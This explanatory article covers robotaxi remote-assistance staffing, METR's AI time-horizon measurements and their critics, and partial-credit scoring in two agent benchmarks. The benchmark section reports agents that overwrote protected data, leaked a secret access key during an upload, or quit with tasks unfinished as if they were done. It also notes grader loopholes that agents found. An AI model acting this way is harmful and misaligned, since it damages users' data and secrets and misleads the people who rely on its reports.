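The city's records show the disruption that the remaining 1% could cause. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars from 2 pm to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold, on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes.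 The city warned that its records probably missed many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports, and that it couldn't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Each car stopped and requested remote assistance as its designers intended, and the trouble came from hundreds doing so at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first.

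### Staffing for an average and for a peak

The average share of time that cars need help is a poor guide to how many people a fleet needs. Suppose each of 1,000 cars alternates between 24.5 minutes of driving alone and 30 seconds of help. Each needs help 2% of the time, so on average 20 cars need it at once. If the requests are independent, the number of cars needing help at any moment has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, and 35 people are enough more than 99.9% of the time.

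A larger fleet also needs fewer remote assistants per car to cover independent requests. A fleet of 100 such cars would need seven for the same reliability, twice as many per car. Vogt said in 2023 that Cruise expected a larger fleet to handle bursts with fewer assistants per vehicle.

Now suppose the traffic lights go out around 300 of the 1,000 cars, and each needs 30 seconds of help after every two minutes of driving. These cars need help 20% of the time, which occupies 60 agents. The other 700 cars still need 14, so the fleet needs 74 agents but has only 35.

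A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually settles. The 35 agents can answer 70 requests a minute. If they take requests in order, the average wait in minutes, W, satisfies

300 / (2.5 + W) + 700 / (25 + W) = 70

which gives a wait of about four minutes for a 30-second answer. At any moment, about 185 of the 300 cars in the blackout would be standing in the street, waiting for an agent. If this happened for six hours once a year, the proportion of time for which the fleet needed help would rise from 2% to 2.004%.

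A bigger fleet doesn't help here, because a blackout affects more cars when more are in the area. An operator can hire enough agents for the peak, take cars off the road or reduce the number of requests. In the example, if the 300 cars could drive for ten minutes between requests instead of two, the fleet would need only about 28 agents and the queue would disappear.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as having a power outage, which gives the cars there more context so they ask less often, and a sudden rise in questions about dead traffic signals sets off an internal alert. The company says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Fewer checks will shorten the queue, but they also remove human review at the junctions where the software used to request it. A lower rate of requests would show that the change had worked as intended,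 but not whether the cars' decisions at those junctions were as good as before.

### Bainbridge's argument and the operators' reply

Bainbridge warned that operators lose the skill they need for the work left to them, and this applies to remote assistance too. People recall what they use often, and they learn to handle a process by acting on it and seeing the results. She also argued that people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens, so someone monitoring a reliable machine will tend to miss the moment it fails. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

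Waymo's arrangement avoids much of the monitoring problem, since its agents answer requests and don't have to watch for trouble. Pooling requests from many cars also gives them practice. At Cruise's rates, one assistant covering 15 to 20 cars would have received about 40 to 50 requests an hour at 12 mph, though each car asked only every 20 minutes or so. The skill problem remains for events that are rare across the whole fleet, such as a pedestrian under a car or a blackout across a third of a city. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, uses recordings of real events in simulations, and gives crashes and other complex cases to a specialist team in the United States. Bainbridge recommended roughly this approach, though she also pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated.

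In San Francisco, some of the leftover work also fell to people who weren't employed to do it. Firefighters sent to the substation where the power cut began had to move a Waymo car out of the way of other crews. Figures for remote assistance don't include their time. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo and local officials agreed at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

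The operators reply that occasional help is a sound permanent design and doesn't mean that the technology is unfinished. Vogt thought 2% to 4% was already so low that reducing it would save little money, and he saw value in having people review some situations. Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who have long advised human truck drivers. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, wants people to regard the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal. The case is strong on ordinary days. With 70 agents on duty at any time supporting four million miles a week, the cars drive about 340 miles for each hour that an agent works, and Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to.

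An operator can also design for bad days by limiting the demand for help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they become overloaded, it brings in more people, moves work to another centre or offers fewer cars to passengers. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and to let cities see the number, length and location of stoppages. Waymo told the utilities commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

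## METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures an AI agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, the time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures how hard a task GPT-5 can do, not how long it can work before it needs a person.

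### From timed experts to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Writing new code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes about 8 hours, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

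METR starts by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. The first study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and the researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks themselves.

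An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score on a scale. For those METR sets a pass mark, usually the target it gave the human experts. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time. The fit has two parameters for each agent: h, the length at which the chance of success is one half, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the chance of success is 80%, or h × (1/4)^(1/β). tdo (2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a running post on the forum LessWrong. The 50% and 80% horizons together imply a β of about 0.81.

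This procedure does not explain why agents fail more on long tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape, not an account of how a model's reasoning fails.

Each run either passes or fails, so an agent that completes 19 of 20 steps gets no credit. The horizon therefore doesn't measure the share of a task an agent completes alone, but it also doesn't measure how much work is left for a human. Suppose two agents fail the same tasks, one because of a single line of code and the other because it misunderstood the assignment. They have the same horizon, although a human could finish the first agent's work in a few minutes and would have to do the second agent's whole job.

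The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent might take half an hour to do a task that takes a person two hours. If an agent spends a weekend solving a thousand one-hour maths problems, METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one problem at the same time. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

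### Always, never and sometimes

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance on each one, or that it reliably does half of them and can't do the rest. GPT-5 was in between. METR found that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

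If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs on a task would all succeed or all fail only one time in 32. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern of agreement across the 26 models in the METR data they reanalysed. A model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that a standard fit predicts from a task's length.

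This matters to anyone who plans to try again after a failure. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing a task on each attempt, six attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time. On GPT-5's mix of tasks, METR observed at least one success no more than about two-thirds of the time, regardless of the number of attempts. Someone would still have to recognise the successful attempt among the failures.

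It also matters whether the user can tell beforehand which tasks the agent will get right, and GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes doesn't measure that. A developer who knows which kinds of job GPT-5 always gets right can hand those over with little checking and keep the hopeless ones, while one who doesn't know has to check everything.

### The constant-hazard model

Many users want to know which tasks an agent can do almost every time, and a 50% figure doesn't tell them. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task (measured in human time), however long it has already been going. This is the rule pⁿ for a chain of n steps, with the steps made very short. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

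p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent succeeds on half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h, and an eighth of those of length 3h. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is h × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h. Its 99% horizon is about h/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could then do tasks of just under nine minutes with 99% reliability.

METR's measurements don't closely match a constant hazard, which would make 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that they were generally four to six times shorter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes at the time, which predicts an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, but METR's figure was 20.

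The table compares the two curves for GPT-5.

| Length of task for an expert | Success with a constant hazard | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

Assuming a constant hazard overestimates GPT-5's success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks at each length are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 35 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 23 hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but the average success rate is 50% for tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% for tasks of 25 minutes, as METR reported. This hypothetical mix is also consistent with the finding that GPT-5 always passed some tasks and never passed others. Ord's assumption could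 therefore be roughly right for a single task even if it is wrong for a whole suite.

The comparison is a less strict test than it looks, though, because METR calculates both horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers. A model's results on long, difficult tasks can therefore change its 80% horizon. Thomas Kwa raised this in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which METR published in January 2026, and added that a more flexible curve would be better.

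The true 80% horizons may be shorter still. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are about a tenth of METR's values. His reason is that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and harder tasks lower the horizon more than easier ones raise it. This correction is probably too large, because Nguyen and Fithian also allowed difficulty to vary among tasks of equal length, and their success curves for the strongest models were nearly the same as an ordinary logistic fit.

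At 99%, the choice of curve matters even more. For GPT-5, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, the mix of easy and hard tasks gives 1 minute, and the logistic curve gives 29 seconds. The mix and the logistic curve both match METR's two published figures exactly, so those figures can't show which is right.

METR would need more tasks to measure a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Kwa estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, whereas its suite at the time had 228 in total. (By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a failure would put the failure rate at 1% or less, with 95% confidence.) The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had broken instructions or an unfair test, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa says that some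 work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile, so METR can't measure the levels of reliability that some buyers need most. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same rate.

### Whose hours, and which tasks

METR's experts are good programmers who have never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A maintainer who hands it to an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of saving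 perhaps a quarter of an hour.

The experts also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes finding the longest tasks on which an agent is still more reliable than the human experts. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Comparing agents with people is fair in principle, since an employer's alternative to an agent is a person who also makes mistakes. But Kwa reports that METR's experts often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If so, their success rate understates human ability, and agents overtake it too easily.

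Horizons vary even more between fields than between groups of people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, similar to the results on METR's own software tasks. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, so an agent that could do a 100-minute programming task half the time would struggle with computer-use tasks longer than a minute or two. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, has a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world.

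The time a task takes a human is sometimes a poor predictor of how hard it is for an agent, and a time horizon then means little. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between the two in tests of video understanding. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

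Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions, and comes with a test a computer can run. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. At the same length, agents did worse on the messier tasks, though they were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. METR adds that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. AI companies can also train models on any task a computer can grade. *How to game the METR plot* argues that many of METR's harder tasks, such as hacking puzzles and machine-learning exercises, are just what developers are training for. Kwa concedes much of this. He says that to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks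 than the companies use in training, which is hard.

For these reasons Kwa warns against assuming that an agent with a horizon of X hours can take over tasks shorter than X, or that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work automated. A better agent may need half as many interventions, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each intervention will take more human labour. Suppose an agent needs ten interventions of six minutes each on a project. Its successor makes none of the simple mistakes and needs only five interventions, but a person takes 12 minutes to understand and fix each failure, so the project still requires an hour of human time.

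Kwa says that to find out how much time agents save, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand. The time horizon doesn't include any of these times.

### Strain on the measure in 2026

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent passes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best agents fail. METR responded by expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

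Changing the tasks changed the measured time horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's new figure was still inside its original 95% confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, but GPT-4's was just below its original interval, which started at 4 minutes.

The intervals are wider for stronger models. The last row of the table comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the other rows come from METR's announcement of the new suite.

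| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little was left to show the limit of its ability. METR's David Rein wrote, as Understanding AI reported, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With so few long tasks, luck on one or two of them can change a model's horizon a lot. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

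Nguyen and Fithian also questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. In October 2026 they dropped it and fitted a spline, a curve whose slope can vary with task length. They found that the difficulty of METR's tasks rises steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart.

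Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted success better than the standard one on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The gain came mostly from GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had judged it fairly unlikely that allowing for a difference between human time and AI difficulty would move horizons that far. The horizons of the strongest AI models changed little. But nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond about 30 hours, where the tasks run out. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could flatten again, and a small gain in ability could then raise a horizon from a day to several days.

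The human times have their own uncertainty, which METR's intervals leave out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that including it makes the intervals 14% wider. Counting the experts' failed attempts raises every horizon by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail probably takes longer than it took the few who finished. If METR's experts were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, even without counting noise in the agent's own results.

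### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite now included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

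Results were weaker on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is its own staff's job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says the staff found none of the designs useful. In another exercise, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

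The models are improving here too. METR rated the designs of Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Apparently a design can pass and still not be worth building. METR has no horizon for such work because it has no automatic test of whether an idea for an evaluation is good, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

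The gap is probably due partly to training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. People disagree about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it carries over poorly, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on tasks set by the companies' own staff.

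A one-week horizon means that the best agents can complete about half of the week-long jobs that come with clear instructions and an automatic test. This does not show that they can do half of the weekly work of an engineer or researcher, who also spends time deciding what is worth doing.

### Why METR trusts the trend more than the values

METR's main defence is that it never asked anyone to rely on the numbers its critics are attacking. Kwa wrote in January that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, but he stands by the rate of growth.

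The growth trend is more certain than any single model's horizon, partly because some errors affect all the horizons alike. If METR's estimates made every task look twice as long as it is, every model's horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same. The same goes for a batch of tasks that happens to suit AI models, since it raises all the horizons together. In the original study, the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, which is much narrower than the interval for any single model. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, so an error of a factor of two would barely change the slope of the trend.

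The reanalyses mostly support the growth trend METR found. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast models are improving, even where its estimates in minutes are wrong.

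A constant error also has a fairly small effect on forecasts. If today's horizons were ten times too long, models would need 3.3 more doublings to reach any given length, which would take 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Moss likewise concluded that correcting the 80% horizons would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

The growth rate has changed over time, and estimates of it depend on the tasks. METR found that horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on its original task suite and every 131 days on the new one. Errors that grow with task length would also distort the estimate. Most of METR's long tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make those tasks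 look too short. The public data can't rule this out.

So far, people who trusted the long-run trend have tended to underestimate time horizons. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The November figure, about a working week, is already close to 40 hours. Also in January, Kwa expected one-month horizons in 2030. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach one month in the middle of 2027.

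It is less clear what a one-month horizon would mean. Every task in the suites Kwa describes is self-contained, but most jobs that take people months involve working with others. He asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback. He thinks the question has no right answer because METR had no tasks in which an agent talks with a person as it works.

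## Partial credit and finished tasks in two agent benchmarks

METR's method gives an agent no credit for a task it nearly finishes. Many other benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) give partial credit, so they can report how far agents get as well as how often they finish. The two numbers can differ widely. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long computer tasks in June 2026, and the best one earned 55% of the available credit but finished only 21% of the tasks.

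### Subgoals and their weights

The progress rate gives credit for each subgoal an agent meets, while strict completion counts only the tasks where it meets every subgoal. Chong and colleagues trace the progress rate to an earlier benchmark, AgentBoard. Someone has to choose the subgoals and decide how to check them. Chong and colleagues write their subgoals as plain notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a language model reads the log of the run to judge whether the agent met each one. They run this judge several times and take the majority answer.

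Some subgoals can also count for more than others. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), each subtask k has a score rₖ between 0 and 1 and a weight wₖ, and the reward for the whole task is

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

The same work can earn different scores depending on how a benchmark divides and weights a task. Suppose an agent fills in all 19 parts of a form but never submits it. If the 19 parts and the submission have equal weights, the agent scores 95%. If the submission counts five times as much as each part, the score is 79%. If each part is instead split into two subgoals and all 39 items have equal weights, the score is 97%.

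For most tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the person who designed the task also wrote the checks. Two other people then did the whole task and reviewed whether the weights were balanced. Several strong agents also tried it, which exposed loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. Li and colleagues weight subtasks equally by default and give the final goal more weight where they think it needs it. Neither benchmark bases its weights on how long a person would take to repair a failed subgoal.

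### OSWorld 2.0

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent works on a desktop computer, mostly by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing and running code. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the employer's rules, match receipts in an inbox to charges in a bank account, find the employee's details in an earlier claim, and respond to an email that arrives while it is working.

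Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The grader checks only the final state of the computer, so the order in which the agent works doesn't affect the score. Code does most of the checking. A language model judges what code cannot, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

The table gives the results at launch, with each model at its best-scoring tool setting and a limit of 500 steps. The last column is calculated from the other two. A finished task scores 100%, so if an agent finishes a fraction C of the tasks and its average score across all tasks is P, its average on the unfinished tasks is (P − C) / (1 − C).

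| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

The four strongest models had partial scores between 41% and 55% but finished only 8% to 21% of the tasks. Even the best model earned, on average, less than half of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. Yuan and colleagues call strict completion the hard "last mile", but that description fits only some runs.

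Opus 4.8's failures were also heavily concentrated in particular tasks. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with 54.8% probability, it would have finished about one task in ten million. It actually finished one in five, because it did some tasks perfectly and many of the others badly.

### Longer runs and longer tasks

Yuan and colleagues conclude that extra inference, or more computation while the agent works, increases partial credit but not task completion. Snorkel AI, which helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, has a leaderboard for the benchmark with results for Opus 4.7 at three step limits, with one action per step.

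| Step limit | Tasks finished | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 39.8% |
| 500 | 13.9% | 49.1% |

The last 200 steps added nine points of partial credit but only one finished task. But going from 150 to 300 steps nearly tripled the number of finished tasks, so the conclusion seems to hold only after an agent has had enough steps to finish the tasks it can do.

Raising Sonnet 4.6's reasoning setting from medium to the highest had a similar effect. Its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5% and its cost from $14.40 to $22.30 per task, but the number of tasks it finished fell from ten to nine.

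Comparing models gives a different result. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was 5 points higher and its completion rate almost 8 points higher. This doesn't show that more computation raises the completion rate, since Opus 4.8 may simply be the better model.

Completion fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer, although partial scores stayed high. Strict scoring may account for part of the fall, because a longer task probably has more checkpoints and the agent must pass all of them.

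Short tasks weren't always easy for agents either. On 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, five models averaged less than 30% of the credit. One reason is that agents act on screenshots that are already out of date. On a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up, an agent correctly located the close button, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked. The time a person needs for a task therefore predicted an agent's success less well than it does on METR's software tasks.

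### Which steps failed

Yuan and colleagues labelled each task with the difficulties it contained, such as editing video or following a tutorial, to find out why runs failed. For three models, they then checked whether each run reached these difficulties and got past them. The models did worst when they had to recover information missing from the instructions or keep track of information as it changed.

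In one of these tasks, an agent fills in a purchase order following rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent works, new messages add an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong order.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed this task, but their failures need different repairs. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row, so a person would have to restore the lost data. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase, which a person would have to add. The number of failed checkpoints doesn't reflect this difference.

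In more than 3,100 runs collected for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues found that failures of planning and memory became dominant as tasks lengthened. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 also did little to correct their mistakes. Recovery and repair made up less than 7% of every model's activity.

Partial credit also doesn't go down when an agent causes damage. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a software project but included a file containing a secret access key. Yuan and colleagues report such side effects in a separate safety audit, so an agent can earn credit for the upload even if it leaks the key.

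### OSWorld 2.0 scores since June

The launch results are already out of date. By early December 2026, the top entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was a run of Claude Opus 5 that finished 44.3% of the tasks and had an overall partial score of 77.7%. Its average partial score on unfinished tasks was 60%, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 in June.

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Another Opus 5 run with the same listed settings finished 31.4% of the tasks and had a partial score of 68.3%. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, warns that the June and August versions of OSWorld 2.0 differ in their tasks and grading, and that some companies test on only a subset. It lists Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 as finishing 41.7% of the tasks with a partial score of 77.9%, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run.

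Steel.dev lists only a partial score for some models, including GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (69.2%). An agent from the company Simular with a similar partial score, 73.0%, finished only 28% of the tasks.

The gap can be even larger on other benchmarks. According to a commenter's summary in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, Claude Mythos 5 met an average of 92.0% of the criteria on a test of legal work, but met all of them on only 16.9% of the tasks. If the 92.0% is an average over tasks, the model averaged about 90% on the tasks it didn't finish. A typical failure was a nearly complete piece of legal work, though a lawyer would still have to find the missing tenth. Typical failures in OSWorld 2.0 had much more missing.

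### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

The agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark type commands into a terminal. The 46 tasks include playing games, reproducing experiments and repairing broken software, such as a program that looks for extreme events in climate data. Each agent has 90 minutes and can see a few simple tests, but most of the credit comes from harder hidden tests, so fitting the work to the visible ones earns little.

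Li and colleagues tested 17 models and counted a task as passed if its reward was at least 0.95. xAI's Grok 4.5 passed 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 tied for second with seven each. The average pass rate across all models was 6.4%. It fell to 3.2% when a pass required a reward of 1, so in about half of the original passes the agent had left something undone.

The low scores are partly a result of how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. They repeatedly ran one of the 17 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging but still solvable in principle. They kept 46 of 120 candidate tasks. The 6.4% therefore does not estimate how much ordinary terminal work agents can finish. It also reflects models from around the middle of 2026, with no Claude model and none as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

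Of the 660 failed runs that Li and colleagues classified, 518 (79%) ended because time ran out. Most of these were far from finished, with average rewards between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is completing a long job within a budget, since agents often take many correct actions without producing a finished result. But because runs were limited to 90 minutes, we can't tell how many of the agents would have finished with a whole day. The OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that extra time might raise partial scores more than completion rates, though the tasks are quite different.

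In another 124 failed runs, the agent stopped before its time was up. Li and colleagues call 14 of these "false finishes", because the agent had a reward of at least 0.75 and quit as if the task were complete. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped with a reward of 0.92 on a database task. Li and colleagues attribute the false finishes to weak self-checking.

Half of the 14 come from a single legal task. Seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 on it, each with about 20 minutes left. The models may share a blind spot, but unclear instructions or an overly strict hidden test could also explain why so many of them missed something on the same task.

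### When partial credit separates models

Li and colleagues argue that a hard benchmark needs partial credit to rank models. Ten of their 17 models had no perfect run, so strict completion gives all ten a score of zero. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 passed no tasks even when a reward of 0.95 counted as a pass, but Kimi K2.6 got further on average, with a mean reward of 0.25 compared with 0.10 for Grok 4.20.

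Partial credit could also reveal improvement early. Of the 782 runs, 90 had a reward between 0.75 and 0.95, and 50 passed. A slightly better model might turn many of those near-misses into passes, and its average reward would probably start rising before its pass rate did. Partial credit also helps locate failures. With only pass or fail scores, a false finish at 0.92 would look the same as a run that stopped after one command.

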